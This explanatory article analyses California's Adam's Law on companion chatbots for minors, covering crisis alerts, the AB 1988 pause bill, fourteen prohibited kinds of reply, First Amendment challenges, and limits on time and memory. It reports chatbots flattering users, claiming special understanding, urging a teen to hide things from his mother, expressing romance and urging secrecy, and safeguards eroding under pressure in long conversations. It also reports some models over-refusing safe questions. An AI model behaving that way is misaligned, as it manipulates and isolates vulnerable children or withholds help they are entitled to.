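A stricter legal trigger makes accurate detection harder. If only a tenth of the 1,500 people faced an imminent threat, and the detector had the same error rates for that narrower group, about 1.3% of its alerts would be correct. A company would need a much more precise system, or people to read the conversations, before it could responsibly tell parents that their child was in immediate danger.

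How much these mistakes matter depends on what an alert does. Showing a crisis-line button to a child who isn't suicidal does very little harm. A mistaken message to a parent can be painful, especially if it reveals something the child had good reason to keep private, and a mistaken visit from the police can be dangerous. It would make sense to offer the crisis line at the first plausible sign, notify a parent when the risk is substantial, and involve emergency services only when the danger is urgent. Adam's Law requires an early referral of some kind, but it requires the one-tap connection only at the same high threshold as the notice to a parent. Companies should offer the connection sooner, which the law allows.

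Alerts could also drive some children away. A teenager who knows that a company may contact his mother might stop confiding in the chatbot, unlink the account or move to a service with weaker rules. Some of those children would turn to a person instead, which would be good, but others might tell nobody. Therapists handle a similar problem by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start. The required disclosure does much the same, although a therapist can also discuss with a child how to tell the parents.

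These risks are a good reason for human review and for the exception for unsafe homes, but a weaker reason to wait until a threat is imminent. By then the child may have minutes left, and the parent has lost the chance to arrange treatment, stay close or make the home safer. The Legislature was right to worry about false alarms, but it could have required better checks before a notice is sent without holding the notice until the threat is imminent.

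### How chatbots have replied in tests

A good protocol also depends on the chatbot's replies, which may be the only part of it a child sees for months. In published tests from 2025, chatbots often handled the clearest cases well but did worse with ambiguous questions and long conversations.

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025). Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide, from very low to very high. The researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest category. For questions one level below, ChatGPT gave a direct answer 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

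Refusing a question isn't always kinder than answering it directly, since some direct answers do no harm. Gemini tended to avoid even questions that clinicians considered safe, such as requests for statistics. More worryingly, the chatbots did little to distinguish between the middle levels of risk, where a distressed teenager's questions may well fall. The researchers asked each question on its own, so the study can't show what would happen after weeks of conversation.

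In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 chatbots, including mental health apps and general-purpose products. They sent each a series of messages simulating a user at increasing risk of suicide. None met their full standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other fourteen met neither. Many didn't give the right emergency number, a simple fault that a referral rule such as California's should fix.

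OpenAI's own tests come closer to Adam's case because some use long conversations, where the family says GPT-4o did worse. In the October 2025 publication with its estimate of users at risk, OpenAI reported results for an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the earlier GPT-5. On a separate set of long conversations, OpenAI estimated its latest models were reliable more than 95% of the time.

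Those are large improvements, though OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and used automated grading for the 91% figure. Clinicians who reviewed replies about mental health for the company agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a score near 100% would be hard to interpret. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the 9% failure rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed 9% of suicidal users.

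In a letter to senators quoted by CalMatters, the Transparency Coalition cited an investigation by Common Sense Media and Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab. The investigation found that safeguards in the chatbots they tested didn't adequately prevent replies that encouraged harmful behavior or worsened minors' mental health conditions.

Companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots children use today and are more useful for designing new tests. The RAND, Pichowicz and OpenAI tests measured only what the chatbot wrote. To find out whether a protocol would help someone like Adam, testers would need to hold long conversations from a child's account over several days, with the default settings on, and record whether the company alerted a parent or offered a crisis line, and how soon.

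### The pause in AB 1988

Assemblymember Gail Pellerin proposed a different response in AB 1988, which would have required a chatbot to stop talking. She introduced the bill in February 2026, and Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a California nonprofit that runs a crisis line, sponsored it.

The first version of the bill, as summarized by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2026), would have made the chatbot pause for 20 minutes if a user's crisis escalated or the user again expressed a suicidal or violent intention. During the pause, the chatbot would have shown ways to reach 988 and messages encouraging the user to seek human support.

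Pellerin amended the bill in April to replace the fixed 20-minute pause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the amended version that month. The first credible sign that a user wanted to harm himself or someone else would have triggered an immediate warning and a referral to 988. A second sign within 72 hours would have paused the conversation until an employee or agent of the company had reviewed it. The reviewer could have ended the pause, suspended the account, or notified "any appropriate contacts or authorities." The bill would have barred the company from describing the pause as a punishment.

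AB 1988 was stronger than Adam's Law in several ways. It would have covered adults, expressly required companies to monitor for crises, and made them consider context instead of relying on keywords. Most importantly, a person would have had to look at the conversation. By the Raines' account, Adam's messages would have met the two-sign test many times, and someone at OpenAI would have had to read them months before he died.

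The pause itself is harder to judge. It would stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers and might interrupt a spiral of despairing thoughts, which was the bill's stated aim. But it would also cut off someone who may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. That person might call 988 or open another chatbot with fewer safeguards. The earlier version limited the pause to 20 minutes, but the amended version set no deadline for the review, so the pause could have lasted all night if the company had too few reviewers.

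Staffing would have been a problem. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 11,335 alerts in the illustrative example, and that many arrived every week, the company would need about 47 full-time reviewers for each million users. Waiting for a second sign would reduce the workload, but perhaps not by much, because a novelist who sets off the detector once will probably set it off again. A better design might have stopped the chatbot from discussing methods while letting it keep talking with the user and help them reach a crisis line.

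AB 1988 passed the Assembly's privacy committee 14–0 and its health committee 16–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. In the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), staff recommended in May that the board, which licenses therapists and clinical social workers, support the bill. It reached the Senate on May 21, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) lists the Senate privacy committee as the bill's last committee and the April text as its latest version. The bill appears to have died in that committee when the session ended on August 31, the day the Legislature sent Adam's Law to the governor.

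## What a chatbot may not say to a child, and the free speech objection

The crisis protocol helps only when a child is already in danger, but Adam's Law also regulates ordinary conversation. Section 21812(d)(5) lists fourteen kinds of reply that a company must take "reasonable measures" to keep its chatbot from giving a child. Some closely resemble messages that the Raines say ChatGPT sent their son. The list is probably the part of the law most open to a free speech challenge, because it restricts what a chatbot writes, not only how a company runs the service.

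### The fourteen kinds of reply

The table groups the items in the signed text, which CalMatters reproduces, by subject.

| Subject | Replies a company must try to prevent |
|---|---|
| Harm | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drinking, narcotics or disordered eating; encouraging the child to cause others physical or severe emotional harm |
| Medical treatment | Attempting to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device |
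| Sexual content | Engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with the child; depicting the child or anyone else in it, including in a deepfake |
| Isolation from adults | Discouraging the child from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or other appropriate adult |
| Staying in the chat | Discouraging breaks; suggesting that the child needs to return frequently |
| Feelings and romance | Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion; expressing or simulating romantic interest; claiming to understand the child through a special or unique relationship |
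| Emotional reliance | Encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Flattery | Using excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context |
| Concealment | Encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide use of the chatbot |
| Money | Asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going; carrying advertising that breaks the law's separate rules |

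Two of these rules closely fit Adam's case. The rule on special understanding would cover the message Maria Raine read to senators, in which ChatGPT compared itself with Adam's brother. The rule on isolation from adults would cover ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam not to open up to his mother.

The rule on sexual content isn't clearly stronger than the one it replaces. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the new law repeals SB 243's provisions for known minors, which covered "sexually explicit conduct." The new rule covers "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material. In California, material is obscene only if, among other things, it is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Some explicit material doesn't meet that test. The ban on romantic interest covers part of the gap. "Obscene matter" is also easier to defend in court than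 the broader term, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity.

The medical rule may cause the most trouble in everyday use. Business groups complained in July that the rule didn't distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith conversation, but lawmakers kept it. If a girl describes a sore throat and the chatbot replies that she probably has a cold, it has arguably attempted a diagnosis. A cautious company might have its chatbot tell every child with a cough to see a doctor.

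Lawmakers did protect one kind of conversation from overcautious filters. The list doesn't prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances.

### Why "reasonable measures" is not a guarantee

The spring drafts required "measures that prevent" the listed replies. Read literally, that phrase means the measures have to work. The final text added the word "reasonable," so one bad reply doesn't by itself break the law.

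A guarantee would be very hard to meet. Suppose a service has a million child users who each receive 50 replies a week. If its safeguards fail once in a million replies, it will send about 50 prohibited replies every week. That is still a lot if the replies encourage self-harm, and a company shouldn't be able to dismiss the children who receive them because they are few.

The law doesn't define "reasonable." A court would probably consider how likely and serious a bad reply was, what the company knew, and how hard it would have been to prevent. A company that tested long conversations and fixed the failures it found would have a good defense even if one bad reply got through. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, and a company that knew this about its own product but did little about it would have a poor defense.

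This standard also makes a case harder to prove. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but a family or prosecutor would need internal records and expert witnesses to show what the company should have done about it.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A filter can catch many replies that mention alcohol or claim to be human. Flattery is more difficult because developers can build it into a model without meaning to. After a model has learned to predict text, they commonly train it on human approval:

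1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, the developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.
4. They adjust the chatbot's model until its answers score well with the reward model.

If raters pick the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score flattering answers slightly higher. Training on many answers can then teach the chatbot to flatter users routinely.

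*Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of SB 1119, traces sycophancy to this stage of training. It quotes *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in which Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths argue that models "inadvertently prioritize data that validates the user's narrative." In their model, the user reasons correctly from the evidence she receives. If the chatbot selects that evidence to fit what she already believes, she becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

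For example, suppose a girl thinks there is a 50% chance that her teacher dislikes her. The teacher has been cold to her three times and friendly three times. If a cold moment is twice as likely when the teacher dislikes her, and a friendly one is twice as likely when the teacher doesn't, the six moments cancel out and the probability stays at 50%. But if the chatbot brings up only the three cold moments and she takes them as a fair sample, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and she ends up 89% sure that her teacher dislikes her, even though the chatbot has told her nothing false.

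Supporters of the bill considered sycophancy less accidental than Batista and Griffiths did. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy called it "a curated design choice." Even if a company doesn't intend sycophancy at the start, it makes a choice when it measures the sycophancy and releases the model anyway. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT was at one point "too agreeable," according to an article quoted in the Children's Advocacy Institute's *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026).

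Developers can intervene at each step. They can tell raters to mark down empty praise, add examples in which the better answer disagrees with the user, and set the reward model to deduct points for flattery. Before release, they can test whether the chatbot drops a correct answer when a user objects. They can also give it stricter instructions for children's accounts.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked the major AI companies to write policies on sycophancy, train the people who rate answers, test models before release and keep revenue goals out of safety decisions. They also wanted companies to recall a product if they couldn't stop it from giving dangerous sycophantic replies. Adam's Law doesn't prescribe any of these training methods, which is sensible because the methods change quickly and a model trained too hard against praise could be cold to a child who needs encouragement.

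### What researchers have measured

The best-known evidence on sycophancy is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which compared 11 leading models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the questions involved deception, illegality or other harms. The 49% is relative, so if people affirmed 40 actions out of 100, the models would affirm about 60.

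The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, and registered their plans in advance so they couldn't choose a favorable analysis afterwards. Even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted sycophantic AI more and wanted to use it again. A company that reduces sycophancy may therefore lose some business.

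The study is strong evidence that sycophancy is common and can change people's judgment in the short term. It is weaker evidence about how far the models depart from good human advice, because the human answers were crowdsourced and strangers may be blunter than friends. Cheng and colleagues studied the general population, not children. One conversation can't show whether the effect fades within days or, as Maria Raine believes happened with Adam, grows over months of use.

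Most of the evidence lawmakers received about minors and companion products consisted of individual conversations. The Children's Advocacy Institute described one that Stanford Medicine reported in 2025, in which a researcher posing as a teenage girl told an AI companion that she was hearing voices. When she said she was thinking of going out into the woods, it replied that this sounded like an adventure. In 2024, the news site Futurism tested a Character.AI chatbot that had been told the user was 15. The chatbot complimented the user, expressed romantic interest and urged secrecy.

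Tests like these show that the products could give such replies but don't measure how often they did. Companies have since changed their models and their rules for minors. A better test would run many conversations over several weeks from accounts set to different ages, and count each kind of reply on California's list.

### From "excessively sycophantic" to "excessive praise"

In the spring and early summer, SB 1119 would have required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies. The June 25 version defined the term in two parts. A reply was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement." It was excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice." Lawmakers took the second part from a California privacy law's definition of a dark pattern,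 a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make.

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and the definition subjective. It asked lawmakers to prohibit specific, identifiable conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, the coalition of AI startups, said the rule was too vague to follow, would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The complaint about vagueness was fair, because an engineer can't tell from a reply whether its main effect is to increase engagement, and a good tutor also makes pupils want to come back.

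The Children's Advocacy Institute made the opposite complaint in its April letter, arguing that "sycophancy" meant excessive praise and left out false empathy, which it considered the greater danger. It compared companion chatbots to romance scams, in which a criminal pretends to love someone to get money. The institute gave two sample replies that it believed the bill would allow. In one, the chatbot said it wasn't human but told the child, "I am your friend." In the other, it said that "the way I feel about you endures forever."

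In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that Senator Padilla clarify the definition. It also suggested aligning the bill with New York's, in response to requests for a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. When lawmakers rewrote the list in August, they replaced "excessively sycophantic" with excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context," and added the rules on romantic interest, special understanding, emotional reliance and concealment. They also added "capable of emotion" to the claims a chatbot may not make about itself.

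The law would now prohibit the institute's second sample, because the chatbot claims to have feelings. The first is less clear. Lawmakers didn't ban simulated friendship, but the chatbot in that sample also says it hears the child's suffering and is there for the child. A prosecutor could call that encouraging emotional reliance.

### Two replies to a discouraged pupil

Suppose a 14-year-old boy studies for a week, gets 52% on an algebra test and tells a chatbot that he is stupid. The chatbot replies that he is one of the most brilliant people it has ever talked to and that no test could measure a mind like his. It adds that it sees who he really is in a way his teachers can't, and that he should come to it whenever he feels low. This reply falls under three of the fourteen rules because it gives him praise that has nothing to do with his work, claims a special understanding of him and encourages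 him to rely on the chatbot emotionally.

Now suppose it replies that 52% must be disappointing after a week of work. It points out that he set up four of the six equations correctly and lost most of his marks on minus signs. It offers to redo one problem with him and suggests he show the corrections to his teacher. This reply also praises him, but in proportion to what he did, and no rule on the list prohibits it.

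The June definition would have made the comparison harder. The second reply offers the boy another problem, which might keep him in the conversation longer, so a company would have had to ask what the reply's main purpose or effect was. Under the final wording, a reviewer can decide from the conversation alone. A company could have several people judge the same thousand replies, see how often they agree, and use the results to train the model.

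Maria Raine had asked senators to prevent sycophancy. The final law deals with flattery, the part that is easiest to recognize, but mostly not with agreement, which is what Cheng and colleagues measured and Batista and Griffiths modeled. If the chatbot had told the boy, without praising him, that the test was unfair and his teacher had never liked him, no rule on the list would clearly cover that reply, although it might do him more harm than being called brilliant. The June definition, which included "validating" a user, might have covered it.

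The law is also still vague in places. Courts ask whether a law gives ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits, and they generally demand more clarity when it restricts speech. "Disproportionate to the context" probably gives enough notice in clear cases such as this one. It is less clear that the rule on emotional reliance does. A chatbot that tells a child it is glad he spoke up might be encouraging reliance, or it might just be polite. Companies can avoid the risk by making their chatbots colder, which would not always be good for the child.

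### Whether a chatbot's reply is protected speech

Under the First Amendment, when a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass that test, so limits on what a chatbot may say are more likely to survive if the First Amendment doesn't protect its replies. Padilla himself raised possible constitutional problems during debate on SB 243, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

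The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had tried to limit how social media companies remove or rank users' posts, and trade groups sued. The Court sent the cases back for more analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's editorial choices as protected speech, even when an algorithm carries them out. The majority did not decide whether that protection applies when an algorithm only gives users more of what they seem to like.

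Justice Amy Coney Barrett addressed that question in a separate opinion. She reasoned that if people decide what to remove and an algorithm applies their decision, the First Amendment protects the result. If a company leaves the decision to a large language model, it is less clear that any human made an "inherently expressive" choice. Her opinion isn't binding, and she left the question open.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff based their defense of the bill on her reasoning. Nobody at OpenAI writes or approves individual replies, and the people who train a model can't fully predict what it will produce. Staff quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI system has no more free speech rights than a toaster, although restricting it may violate people's rights. They adopted his conclusion that if AI is "operating on its own," the government can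 stop it.

*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI output is speech and not conduct. Barthold, who works for the technology policy group TechFreedom, thinks treating it as conduct would be worse because the government could then decide what AI systems may tell people. This concern is serious because a state that could regulate chatbot replies as freely as household appliances could ban criticism of the governor as well as flattery of children.

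Companies can also argue that their chatbots do express human choices, such as those detailed in OpenAI's Model Spec. Committee staff quoted an article in which Eugene Volokh and colleagues grant that a model may be a "conduit" for the views of people who shape it meticulously. But Volokh and his colleagues lean toward protecting AI output, mainly because users have rights to speak and to listen, so the article supports the committee less than the quoted passages suggest. A company that argues it chose its chatbot's words, however, will find it harder to persuade a jury that it isn't responsible for them.

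The best-known ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in the Florida lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. Judge Anne Conway refused Character.AI's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and let it go forward on a product liability theory. She decided only that she wasn't ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, though news reports presented this as a ruling that the First Amendment doesn't protect chatbots. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

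The question is now before another federal court in Florida, where a widow is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University that she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. She argued in October 2026 that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Both cases are about whether a company can be liable after someone dies. A challenge to Adam's Law would be about whether a state can restrict replies in advance, which is a more direct limit on speech, and a court could treat the two questions differently.

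### The user's right to receive information

The free speech argument can rest on people's right to receive information, so it doesn't require software to have rights. Children have this right too, although the state can protect them from some material that adults may see. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because of that right.

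Committee staff acknowledged that children have a right to information but doubted that this right covers text from machines that predict whatever "will keep the child engaged." That description oversimplifies what staff explained earlier in the same analysis, which is that developers train models to be helpful and the pull toward engagement is a side effect. A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT how a bill becomes law receives information in any ordinary sense.

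A better answer is that the list leaves most subjects open. A child can still ask about depression, drugs, sex or politics. The rules mostly restrict how the chatbot treats the child. For example, it may not pretend to be in love with her or tell her to hide something from her parents. But companies may enforce the rules with crude filters. If a girl is rehearsing a love scene for a school play, the chatbot might refuse to read the other part because it can't reliably tell acting from simulated romantic interest.

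Adults can separately object that Adam's Law limits their access to speech in order to protect minors, because it requires any company that doesn't check ages to apply the list to everyone. The trade group NetChoice (2024) cited Supreme Court decisions against such limits when it challenged California's 2024 law on addictive feeds. California can reply that companies are free to check ages, but adults then have to give up some privacy to have an unrestricted conversation.

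Staff also defended the bill by arguing that it covers "abhorrent" content that would probably make an adult liable if he said it to a child. That is a good argument for the rules on self-harm and sexual abuse, but not for the rule on flattery, since an adult can lawfully tell a child that she is the cleverest person he has ever met. After staff wrote the analysis, lawmakers added several of the rules that fit this argument least, including those on special understanding and emotional reliance. If a court applies the strictest test, those rules and the one on flattery are probably the hardest to defend.

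### Challenges in court as of December 2026

No company or trade group appears to have challenged Adam's Law in court by early December 2026. The list doesn't take effect until July 1, 2027, so a suit could still come.

A challenger would have reason to sue promptly. A company that wants a court to suspend a law before trial usually has to show that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and a long delay makes that harder to believe. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI tried to block a Minnesota law on apps that generate fake nude images of real people. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reported that the judge asked why the company had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reported that a judge ruled against xAI in September, apparently in the same case and because of the delay.

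Courts have often sided with the states in recent rulings on comparable laws. The most relevant rulings involve California's 2024 law on addictive feeds, whose standard for age checks is also the fallback in Adam's Law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic feeds are expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. Meta, YouTube and TikTok then brought their own challenges.

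In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while those cases continue. He found that the companies hadn't shown that their feeds express anything. He wrote that a feed that predicts what a user will like is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, called the ruling badly wrong. He argued that a judgment about what a reader will find interesting is an opinion, and that bookstores and publishers make such judgments all the time.

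The mirror argument could apply to chatbots, particularly sycophantic ones that repeat users' beliefs back to them. But a chatbot produces new sentences, while a feed arranges posts that other people wrote. The 2024 law also restricts personalized feeds regardless of their content, whereas the chatbot law prohibits certain replies because of their content. Davila's ruling therefore supports the chatbot law's limits on time and notifications more than its list of prohibited replies.

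Two other decisions show courts becoming more willing to accept online protections for minors. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio on a law that restricts minors' use of social media, as Masnick and Gellis recount on Techdirt. Neither case involved a rule about what a company's own software may say.

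Other courts have sided with the industry. In its 2024 complaint, NetChoice pointed to federal rulings that had blocked laws in Utah and Texas. The Texas law required platforms to monitor and filter certain kinds of content on minors' accounts. That requirement resembles California's list more closely than a limit on feeds does. A court has also blocked a Colorado law that required mental health warnings on social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

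NetChoice opened several new cases in the fall of 2026. In October it asked a federal court to strike down AB 56, California's warning-label law for social media (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). It argues that the state can't force companies to act as its "mouthpiece" (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). In November it sued over New York's warning labels. It also sued that month over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

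The warning-label cases could affect the notices in Adam's Law that remind a child that the chatbot is an AI system. California would be able to defend these notices more easily than the warning labels, because the notices state a plain fact, while companies dispute that social media harms mental health.

If a court strikes down one of the fourteen rules, the law's severability clause keeps in force any provision that can work without it. California could lose the rule on flattery, for example, and still require companies to guard against replies that encourage a child to self-harm.

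## Limits on time, memory, notifications and advertising

According to his parents' complaint, Adam Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. Starting July 1, 2027, Adam's Law will set a default limit of two hours a day on a California child's account. By default, it will also restrict notifications and what a chatbot may carry over from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings.

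### The default settings

Under the signed text, which CalMatters reproduces, a company that allows children must start their accounts with four settings:

- A single continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- The child can chat for at most two hours a day across all the companion chatbots the company controls.
- Push notifications, the messages an app sends to a phone when nobody is using the app, are off.
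- Persistent conversational memory is off, with a looser rule for 16- and 17-year-olds.

The two-hour daily limit covers all of a company's companion chatbots together, so a child can't get more time by switching to another character in the same app. The limit applies separately to each company, however, so a child with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours a day without exceeding any limit.

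The law weakens its session limit by not saying how long a break must last before a new session begins. It also doesn't define a day. If the count resets at midnight, a child who used up two hours before dinner could start again at 12:01 a.m.

The notification rule is one of the few that became stricter over the summer. The June draft blocked notifications only from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours, but the final law turns them off all day. This removes the easiest way for an app to draw a child back, with very little loss to the child.

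### The memory rule at 16 and 17

For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may store past conversations that the teenager can choose to continue, as long as it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile of the user. It may also turn on persistent memory by default if it has "effective guardrails" to keep its safety measures from weakening. The guardrails can stop memory from recalling or extending earlier conversations on subjects the company has identified as risky for children. They can also be "research-backed technical controls," such as limits on long conversations.

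Adam was 16, so the looser rule would have applied to him. A company could give a boy his age a chatbot with memory turned on from the start, without asking a parent. The company would also decide for itself, at least at first, which subjects were risky and whether its guardrails worked.

The law says that reopening a stored conversation doesn't count as memory for a 16-year-old, but the rule for younger children leaves this out, so it doesn't address a 14-year-old who wants to go back to yesterday's algebra. Continuing a conversation is arguably different from using it in a new one, but the distinction isn't obvious, since lawmakers needed to spell it out for older teenagers.

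At every age, the ban on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or preserve preferences, including educational settings. A chatbot may therefore keep a record that a 13-year-old talked about hurting himself last week while discarding what he said about his friends, but the law doesn't require it to keep that record.

That exception matters because OpenAI defends memory partly as a safety tool. The company has built a narrower form of memory, called safety summaries, which carries signs of risk into later conversations. In internal tests, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. So a company can apparently keep track of danger without remembering a child's interests and personal problems. OpenAI has a better argument that memory helps with learning. As O'Leary points out, it lets a teenager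 continue a long project without starting over, although for older teenagers a saved conversation would often serve the same purpose.

### Who can change the settings

A parent whose account is linked to the child's must be able to adjust each of the four defaults. For a child under 16, the parent must also be able to turn off access altogether. If no parent's account is linked, the defaults cannot be changed.

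An emancipated 17-year-old, who is legally independent of her parents, apparently can't lift the limits until she turns 18, because nobody counts as her parent under the law. Other teenagers might be able to lift them without a parent, because the section on parental controls sets no procedure for checking that the linked account belongs to a parent rather than to the teenager or an older friend.

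Companies must promote parental controls with reminders, updates and tutorials. By January 2028, and every two years after that, they must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The law also forbids designs that manipulate people away from those features.

Suppose a 17-year-old girl uses one chatbot for schoolwork and companionship on a Tuesday. In the table below, a parent whose account is linked to hers limits her to three hours a day and 90 minutes per session. The parent also blocks the chatbot from 10 p.m. with Quiet Hours, a setting ChatGPT already offers parents.

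| Time | What she wants | No linked account | Linked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 a.m. | 10 minutes of Spanish practice | Allowed, 110 minutes left | Allowed, 170 minutes left |
| 12:15 p.m. | 15 minutes about a quarrel with a friend | Allowed, 95 left | Allowed, 155 left |
| 4:00 p.m. | 75 minutes of chemistry | Stops after 60, 35 left | Allowed, 80 left |
| 7:00 p.m. | 60 minutes on an essay | Stops after 35, none left | Allowed, 20 left |
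| 11:00 p.m. | Company, because she can't sleep | Blocked, perhaps only until midnight | Blocked until morning |

Without the link, she spends 105 of her 120 minutes on schoolwork and still doesn't finish. If she had talked about her friend for an hour at lunch, she would have had even less time for the essay, because both uses count toward the limit. At 11 p.m. the chatbot won't answer, as lawmakers probably hoped, but it might at midnight.

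With the link, she finishes her homework and the chatbot stays closed all night. Her parent has loosened one limit and added another that the law doesn't require. A less attentive parent might have removed every limit to end an argument.

The chatbot sends her no notifications in either version of the day unless her parent turns them on. Whether it can draw on earlier conversations depends on the company. If the company has no guardrails and her parent hasn't turned memory on, the chatbot starts the 7 p.m. conversation with no information about the quarrel at lunch, though she can reopen last week's conversation about the essay.

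### How stored details change a reply

The software gives a language model memory of a user by saving notes about her and adding them to the model's input along with her next message. The model predicts each reply from all the text it receives, so the notes can change the answer even if she asks exactly the same question as someone else.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes a set of instructions for writing such notes. A model following them reads the old notes and the latest conversation, picks out new information about the user's personality, and combines everything into at most 20 sentences. If a boy complains about his teachers several times, the notes might record that he distrusts adults at school. When he later asks whether to tell a counselor about a problem, the model receives that note with his question.

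*PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a user's stored beliefs or traits improperly influence an answer that should be neutral and factual. A chatbot can harmlessly remember that a girl is learning Spanish, but it does harm if it tells her that her side of a historical dispute is right because its notes record her political views.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared models' answers to questions with and without a user profile placed directly before the question. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. When a long conversation separated the profile from the question, the increase was smaller but didn't disappear.

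*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with models that received the earlier chats. Across three memory systems and five models, memory produced more sycophancy than the plain chat history, and extracting notes from the chats caused a substantial part of the increase. This partly supports California's distinction, for users aged 16 and 17, between reopening an old conversation and building a profile. A summary leaves out context, so it can present one bad week as a lasting fact about a teenager.

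These tests measured agreement, and a rise of seven points doesn't show how much harm a child would suffer.

### Why long conversations weaken safeguards

Turning memory off doesn't help within a single conversation, because the model still receives the earlier messages. If it has already complied with a request it should have refused, that reply is part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Developers also do much of their safety training on short exchanges. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations.

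Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression or psychosis. Concerning replies increased as the conversations went on, even though no conversation lasted more than ten turns. The increase was earlier and sharper when the user sought to depend on the chatbot. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, though Grok was an exception. The simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies, so the study is better evidence of how chatbots fail under pressure than of how often they fail in ordinary use.

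*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that, under prolonged pressure, the share of safe replies from three freely downloadable models fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% by the 51st reply.

The best evidence on teenagers comes from *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Twelve clinicians helped design its 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a program playing teenagers aged 13 to 17. When a chatbot refused something or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it in different ways, including one in which the simulated teenager accepted the limit and one in which he pushed back. The copies were identical up to that point, so the researchers could see the effect of pushing back.

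Failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points, and failures on emotional dependence by 8.8. When the teenager turned down an offer of outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points.

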